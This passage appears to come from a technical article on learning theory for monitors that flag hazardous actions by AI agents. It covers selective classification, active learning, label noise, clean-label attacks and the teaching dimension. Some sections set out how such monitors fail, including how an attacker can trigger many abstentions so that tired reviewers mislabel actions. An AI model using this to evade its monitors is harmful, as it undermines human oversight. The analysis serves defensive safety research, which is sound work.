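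Ruling out missed hazards is the part that takes many labels, as the four-feature class shows. Suppose the true rule is {P, I, U, E}, so that only an action with all four features is hazardous. The six actions with exactly two features (PI, PU, PE, IU, IE and UE) are then all safe, but for each one there is a rule that flags it and none of the other five. The rule {P, I}, for example, flags only PI among the six. A safe label on one action therefore leaves open whether the others are hazardous, and a learner that refuses to risk a missed hazard needs six separate labels. With 20 features, the same argument applies to the 184,756 actions that have exactly ten features. If the agent takes only those actions, each equally often, 1,000 safe labels settle at most about 0.5% of the actions it takes.

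La Malfa and colleagues prove a related result for their monitors. Suppose the dangerous combination consists of ten of 20 fragments, and each conversation the learner sees contains at most ten fragments. After 1,000 labelled conversations, a monitor that catches the dangerous combination with probability 95%, whatever that combination is, must on average also refuse at least 93% of the possible ten-fragment conversations even though they are safe.

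Rules with numerical ranges can be even harder to learn. Suppose an action is hazardous if its two risk scores both lie within certain ranges, so the concept is an upright rectangle. The developer knows that an action scoring (0, 0) is hazardous, and ordinary actions lie on the line where the two scores add up to 1. The rectangle from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.7) touches that line only at (0.3, 0.7), so an action there could be hazardous even if all the others on the line are safe. The same is true of every other point on the line. Each safe label therefore settles only one point, and the unlabelled points stay uncertain however many safe labels the developer collects. Kivinen proved that no finite number of examples is enough for reliable and useful learning of rectangles in two or more dimensions.

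### The price of never being wrong

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the same problem under the name *selective classification*, in which a learner may abstain. The learner trades coverage against *risk*, its error rate on the instances it judges. They focused on "perfect" learning, where the risk must be zero with certainty. The unanimous learner meets this condition in the realisable case.

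They also proved that no other zero-risk learner has higher coverage. Suppose another learner classifies an action on which two surviving rules disagree. Both rules fit every label, so either could be the true concept, and any classification would be wrong under one of them. A zero-risk learner must therefore abstain on the whole disagreement region.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage of the unanimous learner after m random examples is at least

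1 − (1/m) × (ln 2 × min{|H|, |X|} + ln(1/δ)),

where |X| is the number of possible instances. The PAC bound contains ln|H|, but this one contains |H| itself. The reason lies in the third step of the derivation. To bound the errors of one rule, it is enough to count the bad rules, of which there are at most |H|. Abstention depends on which *set* of rules survives, and a class of |H| rules has 2^|H| subsets. For 20 features, the formula again gives about 14.5 million examples for 95% coverage. A rote learner has the same guarantee, so in this case the theorem provides no evidence that the class is helping.

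El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the dependence on |H| is unavoidable in general, using a class in which each rule flags exactly one instance. For example, if exactly one of 10,000 equally common commands is hazardous, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 random examples will not include it. In that case, the labels rule out at most 1,000 commands and leave at least 9,000 in dispute, so coverage is at most 10%. Coverage is this low even though any surviving rule misclassifies at most two commands, the one it wrongly flags and the one it misses.

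With infinite classes, the worst case is zero coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved this for linear classifiers, also called halfspace rules. They placed the instances on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true boundary between them. The region where all rules that fit the labelled examples agree has straight edges and touches the arcs only at those examples, so the learner abstains on almost every new instance.

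That distribution is contrived, and the same paper proves a more encouraging result for data drawn from a mixture of finitely many Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. In that case, only a few of the labelled examples determine the version space, and the learner's guaranteed coverage rises towards 100% as the sample grows. The theorem doesn't establish whether an agent's actions resemble such a mixture, which depends on the agent and the features.

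A developer can also accept a little risk to increase coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a learner that can be set anywhere between zero risk and full coverage, and they bound the risk at every setting. Suppose the unanimous learner covers 50% of actions, and a consistent learner that judges every action has an error rate of at most 5%. If the learner also judges half of the disputed actions, chosen at random, coverage rises to 75%. At most 2.5% of all actions are then errors, which is 3.3% of those judged. The theory so far assumes that labels contain no noise. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that, under certain conditions, a learner that can abstain can still match the best rule in its class when labels are noisy.

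### One threshold is easy, many small pockets are hard

The number of rules in a class is a crude measure of how hard the class is to learn without errors. There are infinitely many rules of the form "hazardous if the risk score is at least t", but a reliable learner handles this class easily because the labels leave only the scores between the highest safe example and the lowest hazardous one undecided.

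That gap is small. Suppose we draw 1,001 actions at random and label all but the last. The last action is in dispute only if its score is the closest of all 1,001 to the threshold on its own side. If no two actions share a score, this can be true of at most two actions, and the unlabelled action is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. The probability of a dispute is therefore at most 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2%.

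Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, introduced the *star number*, a measure that distinguishes this case from the hard ones. The star number of a class is the size of the largest set of instances for which the class contains a base rule and, for each instance, a variant that differs from the base rule on that instance and no other in the set. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, the star number is infinite.

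The star number of single thresholds is two. Moving the threshold far enough to change the verdict on one score also changes the verdict on every score in between, so only the nearest action on each side can change alone. In the four-feature class, the star number is at least six, because the six actions with two features form such a collection around {P, I, U, E}. In the class where exactly one of 10,000 commands is hazardous, it is at least 9,999. If the base is the rule for one command, switching to the rule for another changes the verdict on only those two commands, so the 9,999 commands other than the base rule's own form such a collection.

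Hanneke connected the star number to abstention. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of instances still in dispute after m random examples is at most a constant times (star number + ln(1/δ))/m, whatever distribution the examples come from. A developer who knows the star number is small can therefore rely on high coverage without studying the distribution.

Suppose hazards lie in a single band of the risk score, from a to b. If the band can be arbitrarily narrow, the star number is infinite, because a tiny band could sit around any score that the developer has not yet tested. Hanneke and Yang also calculated that if the band must be at least w wide, on a scale from 0 to 1, the star number is between 2/w, rounded down, and that number plus two. It is 20 to 22 when w is 0.1, and 200 to 202 when w is 0.01. The developer can therefore look for evidence that hazardous bands are never narrower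 than a certain width. Such evidence limits the number of examples needed, and without it no number of safe examples excludes a hazardous band between them.

An infinite star number harms ordinary accuracy much less. Hanneke showed that if the VC dimension is finite, the best error bound covering all consistent learners then shrinks in proportion to (ln m)/m instead of 1/m. Tiny pockets can leave a learner that may never err with no coverage, but they raise the error bound for a learner that may err by only a logarithmic factor, because a pocket that random examples keep missing contains few actions.

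### When cases arrive one at a time

An agent's actions don't always resemble random draws. They may come in an order that depends on earlier verdicts, or that an attacker controls. In *online* learning, the learner judges each action as it arrives and then sees the correct label. The theory makes no assumption about the order of the actions.

The strictest version is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which the learner may abstain but must be right whenever it gives a judgement. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) reviews the main results for finite classes. The unanimous learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times, because each label it receives after an abstention removes at least one surviving rule. If the learner may make k mistakes, the bound falls to (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For the 2²⁰ rules over 20 features,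 allowing one mistake lowers the bound from 1,048,575 abstentions to 2,048.

| Mistakes allowed | Upper bound on abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | about 305 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |

A simple strategy achieves the figure for one mistake. When the surviving rules disagree about an action, the learner counts the rules on each side. If the smaller side has at most 1,024 rules, the learner follows the larger side. If that is a mistake, at most 1,024 rules remain, and the learner abstains on every later dispute, which can happen at most 1,023 times. If both sides have more than 1,024 rules, the learner abstains, and either answer removes more than 1,024 rules. Starting from a million rules, this can happen fewer than 1,024 times.

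The one mistake may be a missed hazard, because the learner follows the larger side even when the smaller side classifies an action as hazardous. Whoever controls the order of the actions can decide when the mistake happens. Accepting one mistake to avoid a million interruptions makes very good sense if the worst outcome is a deleted draft, but not if it is a deleted customer database.

Zhang and Chaudhuri's results also cover infinite classes. Their *extended Littlestone dimension* is the total number of mistakes and abstentions that the worst possible sequence can force on a learner allowed k mistakes. Their algorithm achieves this number for any class, so no deterministic learner has a better worst case. With four possible thresholds and no mistakes allowed, the number is three.

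Thresholds on a continuous score are no longer easy to learn when an adversary chooses the examples. The adversary can always present a score between the highest one labelled safe and the lowest one labelled hazardous. A learner that is not allowed to make mistakes has to abstain. The correct label then narrows the gap, but the adversary can keep picking scores inside it forever. With random examples, a learner with 1,000 labels was unsure about 0.2% of actions for the same class.

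### When the learner chooses the questions

A learner may need fewer examples if it picks which actions a person should label, which researchers call *active learning*. With the ideal question, either answer eliminates half of the remaining rules. If every question does this, about log₂|H| answers identify the true rule.

Lists of required features allow exactly this. In the four-feature class, the learner asks about PIU, PIE, PUE and IUE, each of which lacks one feature. If PIU is safe, the true rule requires E, and if PIU is hazardous, it does not. Each answer halves the number of remaining rules, and the fourth leaves one. With 20 features, 20 such questions identify the rule exactly, whereas 338 random examples only limited its errors to 5%.

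These questions are about actions that have all the features but one, and such actions may never have occurred. The learner would have to make them up, and the person would have to judge a description instead of a real event. If the learner can only select from logged actions, it may not be able to ask the useful questions.

Jessica Taylor's post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* compares active learning with two other approaches, with an eye to AI systems whose concepts must hold up in new situations:

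- *Uniform convergence* is the approach behind the PAC bound. If the class is small enough, a rule that does well on the training examples will probably do almost as well on new ones. This holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, or a very similar one.
- *Online learning* drops that assumption, and nature may even choose the cases adversarially. For some classes, the theory still bounds the total number of errors. It doesn't determine when they happen, so one of them could fall on a pivotal decision.
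- *Active learning* looks for the cases on which the surviving rules disagree and asks about them in advance. Taylor considers it the one approach of the three that might learn the right concept without any mistakes along the way.

She then gives an example where halving fails. Suppose the survivors include a base rule and, for each of many cases, a variant that disagrees with the base rule only on that case. If the base rule is correct, each question can eliminate at most one variant. For example, suppose the base rule is {P, I} over 20 features, with one variant for each of the 2²⁰ possible actions. If each question could eliminate about half the survivors, the learner would need about 20 answers, but here it has to ask about all 1,048,576 actions to be certain. Taylor notes that this could happen if the hypothesis class consisted of computer programs, since it is easy to add one exception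 to a program.

Her base rule and its variants have the same structure as the collections in Hanneke and Yang's definition, so a class that contains them has a star number at least as large as the number of exceptions. Hanneke and Yang proved a lower bound on the number of questions that any active learner needs, in the worst case, to reach an error rate of ε when it selects its questions from a pool of random examples. The bound is a constant times the smaller of the star number and 1/ε. At ε = 0.001, this is on the order of 1,000 questions if the star number is at least 1,000. A learner looking for a single threshold needs only about ten, because it can repeatedly ask about the middle of the disputed range.

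A commenter on Taylor's post suspected that the result depended heavily on the choice of hypothesis class. The reply agreed that a class tends to be either hard to split or not very general. As a possible solution, Taylor mentions favouring the base rule because it has a shorter description than its variants, but she does not know whether this would work. It would let the learner stop asking sooner, but it would give up the guarantee, because variants with exceptions that nobody has asked about would still fit all the labels.

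## What is proved when some labels are wrong

One wrong label makes strict elimination discard the true rule. Suppose that rule is {P, I}, and the developer has given the three labels from the main example: PIU is hazardous, and PU and IU are safe. These labels leave two candidate rules, {P, I} and {P, I, U}. The learner then queries PI, an irreversible change to production, and a reviewer marks it safe after noticing that somebody approved it. That label eliminates {P, I} and leaves {P, I, U}, which misses two of the four hazardous actions, PI and PIE.

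The learner gets no sign that anything is wrong. A later correct label can expose the mistake only if it is for PI or PIE, since the two rules agree about the other 14 actions. A learner that asks only when surviving rules disagree will never ask again, because it has only one rule left.

This can happen even when labels are fairly reliable. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 20 labels contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 338 examples in the PAC calculation for 20 features would contain about 17 wrong labels, and the true rule would match all 338 labels with a probability of about 1 in 34 million.

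A wrong label sometimes empties the version space, but the learner cannot then tell that the label was the cause. Koriche and Quinqueton (2003), in *Robust k-DNF Learning via Inductive Belief Merging*, call this a collapse and give two possible causes, errors in the examples and a hypothesis class that cannot express the target concept. Laird (1993), in *Weighing Hypotheses*, treats separating noise from faulty hypotheses as a central difficulty, and weighs hypotheses by Bayesian probability instead of eliminating them.

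### A hazard marked safe and a safe action marked hazardous

Marking a hazard as safe narrows G. In the example, the wrong label changes G from {P, I} to {P, I, U}, so even a developer who blocks everything that any surviving rule flags will let PI and PIE through. Acting on G no longer guarantees that the agent catches every hazard. Unless the wrong label empties the version space, the rule in S stays the same, and it still raises no false alarms if the hazardous labels are right.

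Marking a safe action as hazardous widens S. Suppose PIU is again hazardous, and a reviewer wrongly marks IU hazardous too. The learner deletes P from the rule in S, leaving {I, U}, and every surviving rule now raises false alarms on IU and IUE. The error also removes the correct rule, {P, I}, which can cause missed hazards later. Correctly labelling PU and I as safe then leaves only {I, U}, which misses PI and PIE.

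Wrong labels affect the "any of" learner differently, because it flags every feature not yet seen in an example labelled safe. Marking a safe action hazardous does not change its rule, but marking a hazardous action safe makes it permanently stop flagging any of that action's features, including the dangerous one. This learner therefore needs its safe labels to be correct.

When hazards are rare, most of the "hazardous" labels can be wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is hazardous, and reviewers mislabel 5% of hazardous actions and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, they correctly mark 95 of the 100 hazards, but they also mark 4,995 safe actions hazardous. About 98% of the hazardous labels are then wrong, compared with 5 of the 94,910 safe labels. The developer can protect S by rechecking the 5,090 hazardous labels. Protecting G takes much more work, since the five missed hazards could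 be anywhere among the 94,910 actions labelled safe.

### Examples with slightly wrong descriptions

Hirsh (1990), in *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency*, proposed a way to handle small errors in the data. Data have *bounded inconsistency* if a small change to the description of any bad example would make it a good one. To keep rules that narrowly miss an example, Hirsh's *Incremental Version-Space Merging* uses intersection instead of elimination. For each example, the learner collects every rule that fits at least one description close to the recorded one, then keeps only the rules that appear in every collection.

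Suppose every rule has the form "hazardous if the risk score is at least t", and recorded scores can be off by up to 0.05. Reviewers label an action with a recorded score of 0.52 as safe and one with a recorded score of 0.50 as hazardous, so no threshold fits both. The true score of the safe action could be as low as 0.47, and that of the hazardous action could be as high as 0.55, so the learner keeps every t above 0.47 and up to 0.55.

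If no score is off by more than 0.05, the true rule is in every collection, so it is not ruled out and the unanimity guarantee holds again. A new action's score can also be off, so the learner should call the action hazardous only if it scores at least 0.60, and safe only if it scores at most 0.42.

This works much less well with yes-or-no features. If a description can be wrong about one feature, an action described as PIU could really be PIUE, which all 16 rules flag, so a hazardous label on it eliminates no rules. The three safe labels in the example eliminate only the rule { }. The true rule is among the 15 that remain, but those 15 agree on only two actions, PIUE and the action with no features.

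Koriche and Quinqueton object that the developer must know which alternative descriptions to allow, that a bad choice can still cause a collapse, and that the number of version spaces held in parallel can grow exponentially. Their own method uses rules that join conditions with "or". For each rule, it counts the conditions the learner would have to add or delete to classify each example correctly, and it keeps the rules with the smallest total. Some rule always has the smallest total, so this version space never becomes empty. However, whenever a rule fits all the labels, the method returns the ordinary version space. It therefore gives no protection when some rule fits a wrong label along with all the others, as with the label on PI.

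### Keeping every rule that is nearly the best

A learner can instead keep every rule that contradicts at most k labels. If at most k labels are wrong, the true rule is among those kept, so any judgement on which all the kept rules agree is correct, as before.

In the example with the wrong label on PI, 12 of the 16 rules contradict at most one label. All 12 classify PIUE as hazardous and P, I, U and the action with no features as safe, but they differ on the other 11 actions. The tolerant learner therefore classifies only five actions, all correctly, while strict elimination classified all 16 and got two wrong.

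PIU is now in dispute even though a reviewer marked it hazardous, because it is the only action with that label and the label could be the one mistake. If a second reviewer also marks PIU hazardous, and at most one of the five labels is wrong, only four rules remain and the learner judges ten actions correctly. A second review of each hazardous example can therefore help the learner a lot when a developer has very few of them.

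Developers rarely know how many labels are wrong, but if the examples are random draws, a statistical bound can replace that number. Wiener and El-Yaniv did this with a method called LESS, the low-error selective strategy. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, describe it in three steps:

1. Find a rule with the lowest error rate on the training labels.
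2. Keep every rule whose training error is within a fixed margin of the lowest.
3. Judge an action only if all of these rules agree about it.

For m examples and a class of VC dimension d, the margin is

4 × √((2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m),

where e ≈ 2.718. With probability at least 1 − δ, every judgement then matches that of the best rule in the class, meaning the rule with the lowest true error rate.

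For lists of 20 features and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 72 percentage points with 10,000 examples, so wide that the learner keeps almost every rule. With a million examples, it is still 9 points. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's improved method, ILESS, has a margin that shrinks when the best rule makes few errors. By their formula, the margin with a million examples is about 2 points if the best rule contradicts 5% of the training labels, and 0.4 points if it contradicts none.

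How much the learner abstains also depends on the class of rules. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv measure this with Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient*, which takes the rules close to the best one and divides the share of actions on which at least one of them differs from the best by the largest share on which any single one does. Thresholds that each differ from the best on at most 1% of actions together differ from it on at most 2%, so the coefficient is 2. In the class with one hazardous command among 10,000, rules that each differ from the true one on two commands together differ from it on all 10,000, so the coefficient is 5,000.

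To check for unanimity before judging an action, the learner has to find the lowest-error rule that gives the opposite verdict and see whether that rule falls within the margin. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv call this a difficult problem whose solution heuristics can only approximate.

Tolerating rules that contradict some labels, instead of eliminating them, weakens what can be guaranteed. With LESS, unanimous judgements are guaranteed to match only the best rule in the class, which may itself be wrong, and this guarantee holds only with high probability and only for random examples. If the best rule misclassifies 3% of actions, unanimous judgements can repeat those errors. A single incident report can also no longer eliminate a rule. That protects the learner from a careless reviewer, but it also means that one genuine, well-documented accident may not change what the agent is allowed to do.

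### Labels that flip at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the simplest kind of noise, in which every label has the same probability η of being flipped, independently of the others, and η is below one half. Their learner picks the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. The number of examples it needs follows from four steps:

1. The true rule contradicts a label only when the label has flipped, so it contradicts a share η of labels on average.
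2. A rule that misclassifies a share ε of actions contradicts a label if exactly one of the two, the rule or the label, is wrong. This happens for a share η + ε(1 − 2η) of labels.
3. The gap between the two rules is ε(1 − 2η). For ε = 0.05, it is 4 percentage points when η = 0.1, and 2 points when η = 0.3.
4. The learner has to measure the contradiction rate of every rule to within half the gap. The number of examples this takes grows with the inverse square of the gap.

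For a finite class, a standard probability bound then gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The noise therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 when η = 0.1, 6.25 when η = 0.3, and 100 when η = 0.45. At η = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so no number of examples is enough.

For lists of 20 features with ε and δ at 0.05, the formula requires 14,042 examples even without noise, while the noise-free formula requires only 338. The number is larger because the proof measures each rule separately, which puts ε² in the formula instead of ε. A sharper calculation compares each wrong rule with the true one only on the actions where they differ. It replaces ε in the noise-free formula with ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))).

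| Probability that a label flips | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Examples, measuring each rule separately | Examples, comparing each rule with the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14,042 | 338 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 21,940 | 843 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 87,760 | 4,039 |

Random noise is thus affordable if the developer can collect a few thousand labels, but not with a few dozen incidents.

The learner also needs an efficient way to find a good rule. Kearns (1998) reports in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* that Angluin and Laird gave an efficient algorithm for learning lists of required features, which tolerates noise rates approaching one half. Kearns generalised this to *statistical queries*, in which the learner never looks at individual examples and asks only for estimates, such as the share of actions that are both approved and marked hazardous. He proved that any class of rules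 that can be learned efficiently this way can also be learned efficiently with random label noise, if the learner knows an upper limit on the noise rate that is below one half.

Suppose a log holds 10,000 actions, 4,000 of them approved, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If only unapproved actions can be hazardous, about 400 approved actions should be labelled hazardous by mistake. If 200 of the approved actions are hazardous, about 560 should have that label. The learner therefore drops the requirement U only if the count is well above 400, whereas candidate elimination would drop it after the first such label.

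Rare hazards make this much harder. If 1 in 1,000 actions is hazardous and η = 0.1, the true rule contradicts 10% of labels, while a rule that flags nothing contradicts 10.08%. The learner needs a very large random sample to tell these rules apart. Collecting hazards separately avoids part of the problem here too.

### Errors that depend on the case

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely spread evenly over all actions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) describes several weaker assumptions about noise. *Massart noise* allows the probability of a wrong label to vary between actions, as long as it stays below a fixed limit that is less than one half. *Tsybakov noise* allows this probability to come arbitrarily close to one half, but limits how many actions come that close. Tsybakov noise suits a concept with a blurred boundary, where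 reviewers agree about most actions and are nearly guessing about a few.

Adding reviewers helps less near such a boundary. If three reviewers independently mislabel an action with probability 10%, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, but if each is wrong 45% of the time, the majority is still wrong 42.5% of the time. These errors also fall on the actions that separate the remaining rules, which are the ones a learner would query to choose among them.

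The *agnostic* setting makes no assumption about how labels depend on actions. It even covers reviewers who make the same mistake every time.

### Almost no errors of one kind

*Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, 2009) keeps this general setting but asks for one-sided error. A *positive-reliable* classifier has no false positives, which is what a spam filter needs if it must never discard real mail. If "hazardous" is the positive label, a *negative-reliable* classifier misses no hazards, because it has no false negatives. A learner with the negative-reliable goal may miss hazards at a rate of up to ε, and its rate of false alarms must be at most ε above that of the best negative-reliable rule in the class.

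They achieve this by deliberately adding more noise. For the negative-reliable goal, the learner changes slightly less than half of the safe labels (a fraction 1/2 − ε/4) to "hazardous" and leaves the hazardous labels alone. It then looks for a rule with a low error rate on the altered labels. Flagging an action that reviewers always mark safe now raises the expected error by only ε/2, while failing to flag one that they always mark hazardous raises it by 1. With ε = 0.05, one missed hazard counts as much as 40 false alarms. However, the learner has to find a rule whose error on the altered labels is within ε²/2, or 0.00125, of the lowest possible.

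Kalai and colleagues also pair the two kinds of classifier and abstain when they disagree. Kivinen did the same without noise, but here each classifier may make a small share of the errors it is meant to avoid. In another version, the developer sets an acceptable rate for each kind of error. The algorithm for that version learns pairs of halfspaces, but its proof assumes that instances are spread uniformly over a ball, and its running time grows exponentially in 1/ε. *Distribution-independent Reliable Learning* (2014) removed the distributional assumption for some other classes and gave the first evidence that learning to abstain in this way may be strictly easier than ordinary agnostic learning.

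All of these guarantees measure errors against the labels, because the agnostic setting has no separate notion of the truth. Suppose 5% of labels flip at random. Every kind of safe action then sometimes gets a hazardous label, so the only rule that never contradicts a hazardous label is one that flags everything. The theorem compares the learner with that rule, so it guarantees almost nothing. The theorem is more useful if reviewers sometimes overlook a hazard but never mark a safe action hazardous, because the true rule then never contradicts a hazardous label, which makes it negative-reliable.

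Setting a tolerance does not solve this for rare hazards. If 5% of labels are wrong and 1 action in 1,000 is hazardous, actions that are labelled hazardous but not flagged make up 4.995% of all actions under the true rule and 5.09% under a rule that flags nothing. A tolerance that is 0.1 percentage points too high therefore allows a rule that flags nothing.

### Correct labels on examples that an attacker chose

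In a *clean-label* attack, an attacker misleads a statistical learner without falsifying any label. Suppose the true threshold on a risk score is 0.4, and an attacker fills the log with harmless actions that score 0.1. Every label is right, but a rule with its threshold at 0.7 now looks almost as accurate as the true one, because very few examples lie between 0.4 and 0.7. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that may abstain in response to such attacks when labels contain no noise. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) continues this work.

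Heinzler's master's thesis corrects some inaccuracies in the 2023 argument and then adds random label noise. In each round, the learner receives either an action drawn from a fixed distribution it knows or a replacement chosen by the attacker. The attacker may replace as many actions as they like, and the learner never finds out which ones were replaced. The learner judges the action or abstains, and then sees a label that is correct with probability 1 − η. Wrong judgements always count as errors, but abstentions count only on actions that the attacker did not replace.

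The method learns a single threshold on a score between 0 and 1:

1. The learner abstains on every score in the disputed interval and judges every other score.
2. It divides the disputed interval into three parts that are equally likely under the known distribution.
3. It waits until M labels have arrived in the middle part, where M = 16 ln T/(1 − 2η)² and T is the total number of rounds.
4. It discards every threshold whose error rate on those M labels exceeds the lowest by more than (1 − 2η)/2, and starts again with the smaller interval.

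The learner waits for examples in the middle part so that the attacker cannot control the result by adding many examples elsewhere. At least half of the M examples lie on one side of the true threshold. Any threshold in the outer part beyond those examples misclassifies all of them, so the learner can usually discard that whole part.

Heinzler proves that, over the whole run, the learner makes in expectation at most one more error against the noisy labels than the true rule would. The bound on abstentions grows with the square of the logarithm of T. For a million rounds, it is about 28,000 when η = 0.1 and 84,000 when η = 0.3. One step of the proof wrongly assumes that thresholds that disagree with the true one on just over half of the M examples disagree on all of them. Halving the margin in step 4 and doubling M fixes this. The bounds rise to about 49,000 and 141,000, but they grow with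 T in the same way.

The result covers only thresholds under a known distribution with random noise, although Heinzler notes that it extends easily to Massart noise. Tsybakov noise and richer classes remain open. Learning is harder when an attacker can corrupt the examples as well as the labels, and Kearns reports that researchers had had considerably less success finding efficient algorithms for that case.

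The thesis also does not penalize the learner for abstaining on the attacker's actions. If a coding agent asks a person whenever its monitor abstains, an attacker can trigger any number of extra prompts. Tired reviewers are one source of wrong labels, so the attack could raise the noise rate that the proof treats as fixed.

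## What is proved when labellers know only some of the hazards

Careful labellers can still miss a hazard they have never thought of. Suppose the true concept is again (P and I) or (U and E), which the four-feature class cannot express, and the developers know only about the first part. The three correct labels from the main example (PIU hazardous, PU and IU safe) then leave two candidates, {P, I} and {P, I, U}. Both miss the unapproved transfers of data, which are UE, PUE and IUE.

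### How a new kind of hazard comes to light

One correct label on any of the three missed actions (UE, PUE or IUE) empties the version space. For example, if somebody labels UE hazardous, a rule that flags both UE and PIU can include only features they share, which leaves {U} and { }. Both of these rules also flag PU, which is safe, so no rule fits all the labels.

Whether this happens depends on the earlier labels. Suppose the learner has only two labels, PIU hazardous and PU safe, when someone reports IUE, in which the agent emailed a customer list to a stranger. The rules {I} and {I, U} fit all three labels. The learner now treats irreversibility as the danger and still classifies UE and PUE as safe. The developer has an example of the new hazard but gets no warning that the class can't express it until the next label, IU safe, rules out both rules. Safe labels on actions that resemble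 known hazards are therefore also useful because they reduce the number of wrong rules that could fit the next incident.

The label on the new action also has to be correct. A labeller who doesn't know about the hazard will mark UE safe, and that label fits both surviving rules. In practice, the correct label may come only after an incident the developers did not foresee.

Suppose the developers switch to a richer class that allows two lists of features joined by "or". This class contains the true concept. {P, I} alone fits the three labels, and so does (P and I) or (U and E), but the two classify UE differently, so the learner abstains and asks. If the developers still don't know about the hazard, they answer "safe", which eliminates the true concept. The learner now asks about UE instead of silently getting it wrong, but asking helps only if the person who answers knows about the hazard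 or admits to being unsure.

### Labels cannot choose the features

A small class of functions can fit all the labels and still be a poor choice. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example. An unknown function takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is that it returns its input, which would give 0 for 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same three observations but returns 9 for 0. The two functions belong to different classes of 361 functions each, so the usual sample-size bounds are the same for both classes. These bounds limit how much worse a rule can do on new cases than on the training data, but they don't show which small class contains the true function.

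The paper traces this problem to Hume and to Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman's example is the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later.

The same thing can happen with hazards. Replace the feature P with a feature P*, which is present when an action either touches production or sends data outside, but not both. The class of lists over P*, I, U and E also has 16 rules. None of the three labelled actions sends data outside, so P and P* agree on all of them, and the survivors are {P*, I} and {P*, I, U}. Now compare the verdicts on two new actions:

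| Action | Both survivors using P | Both survivors using P* |
|---|---|---|
| PIUE | hazardous | safe |
| IUE | safe | hazardous |

Each learner is unanimous, but the learners contradict each other on both actions. P* looks contrived because of what people already know about production systems, and the three labels don't contain that knowledge.

Past success doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues prove by counting that, however many learning problems someone has solved, every possible function for the next problem is consistent with that record and appears in the same number of possible continuations. They propose favouring rules that a short program can compute from information already at hand. Another predictor can then do better only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. The ideal version of this method can't be computed, and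 they offer it as a standard for learners. This is a reason to give a hazard learner a lot of background knowledge at the start, but it would not make the learner's unanimous judgements certain.

### Four examples from a teacher who knows the rule

Some labellers know the whole concept and can teach it very quickly. Goldman and Kearns introduced the *teaching dimension* of a class, which is the fewest examples a teacher can use to uniquely identify the hardest concept in the class.

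To teach {P, I, U}, the teacher needs four examples:

1. PIU is hazardous, so the rule does not require E.
2. IU is safe, so the rule requires P.
3. PU is safe, so the rule requires I.
4. PI is safe, so the rule requires U.

Three examples are not enough to teach the rule {P, I, U}. Only a hazardous label on PIU rules out {P, I, U, E}, and it takes a separate safe action to show that each of P, I and U is necessary. No rule in the four-feature class needs more than four examples, so the class has a teaching dimension of four.

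The saving is larger with more features. With 20 features, a rule that names three of them still takes four examples, one hazardous and three safe, while a learner that asks its own questions needs 20. If rules can also require a feature to be absent, the teacher needs a second hazardous example to show which features don't matter. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the number of examples for this class of rules as the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1, where r is the number of features the rule uses and n is the number available, and credits the result to Goldman and Kearns.

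The teacher has to know the rule to choose these examples, because they start from an action with exactly the features in the rule and then remove one feature at a time. Developers who believe that the rule is {P, I} would show PI as hazardous, and P alone and I alone as safe. All three labels are also correct under the true rule, (P and I) or (U and E), but they leave {P, I} as the learner's only candidate. The teaching succeeds in passing on the developers' belief, so the learner misses the same three hazards as they do.

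A learner can manage with even fewer examples if it draws inferences from the teacher's choice of examples. If it assumes that the teacher always shows the hazardous action with the fewest features, PIU alone identifies {P, I, U}. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* studies how much such cooperation can reduce the number of examples without "coding tricks", such as agreeing to use the tenth instance on a list to teach the tenth concept. It shows that two examples are enough to teach a list of features of any length.

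This kind of inference is risky for hazards. If PIU came from an incident log, nobody chose it for having few features, and it may be a coincidence that the migration was unapproved. The learner would also treat UE's absence from the lesson as evidence that UE is safe, when the teacher had never thought of it.

### A teacher who can answer "I don't know"

In *Learning from a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (1994), Frazier, Goldman and colleagues gave the learner a different goal, which is to learn what the teacher knows and identify the gaps in that knowledge. Frazier and colleagues published a journal version in 1996.

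The teacher labels each instance "+" for hazardous, "−" for safe or "?" for unknown. The teacher must also be consistent, which means it may answer "?" only when the rules in the class that agree with all its definite labels disagree about the instance. If all of those rules flag the instance, the teacher must label it "+", and if none does, the teacher must label it "−".

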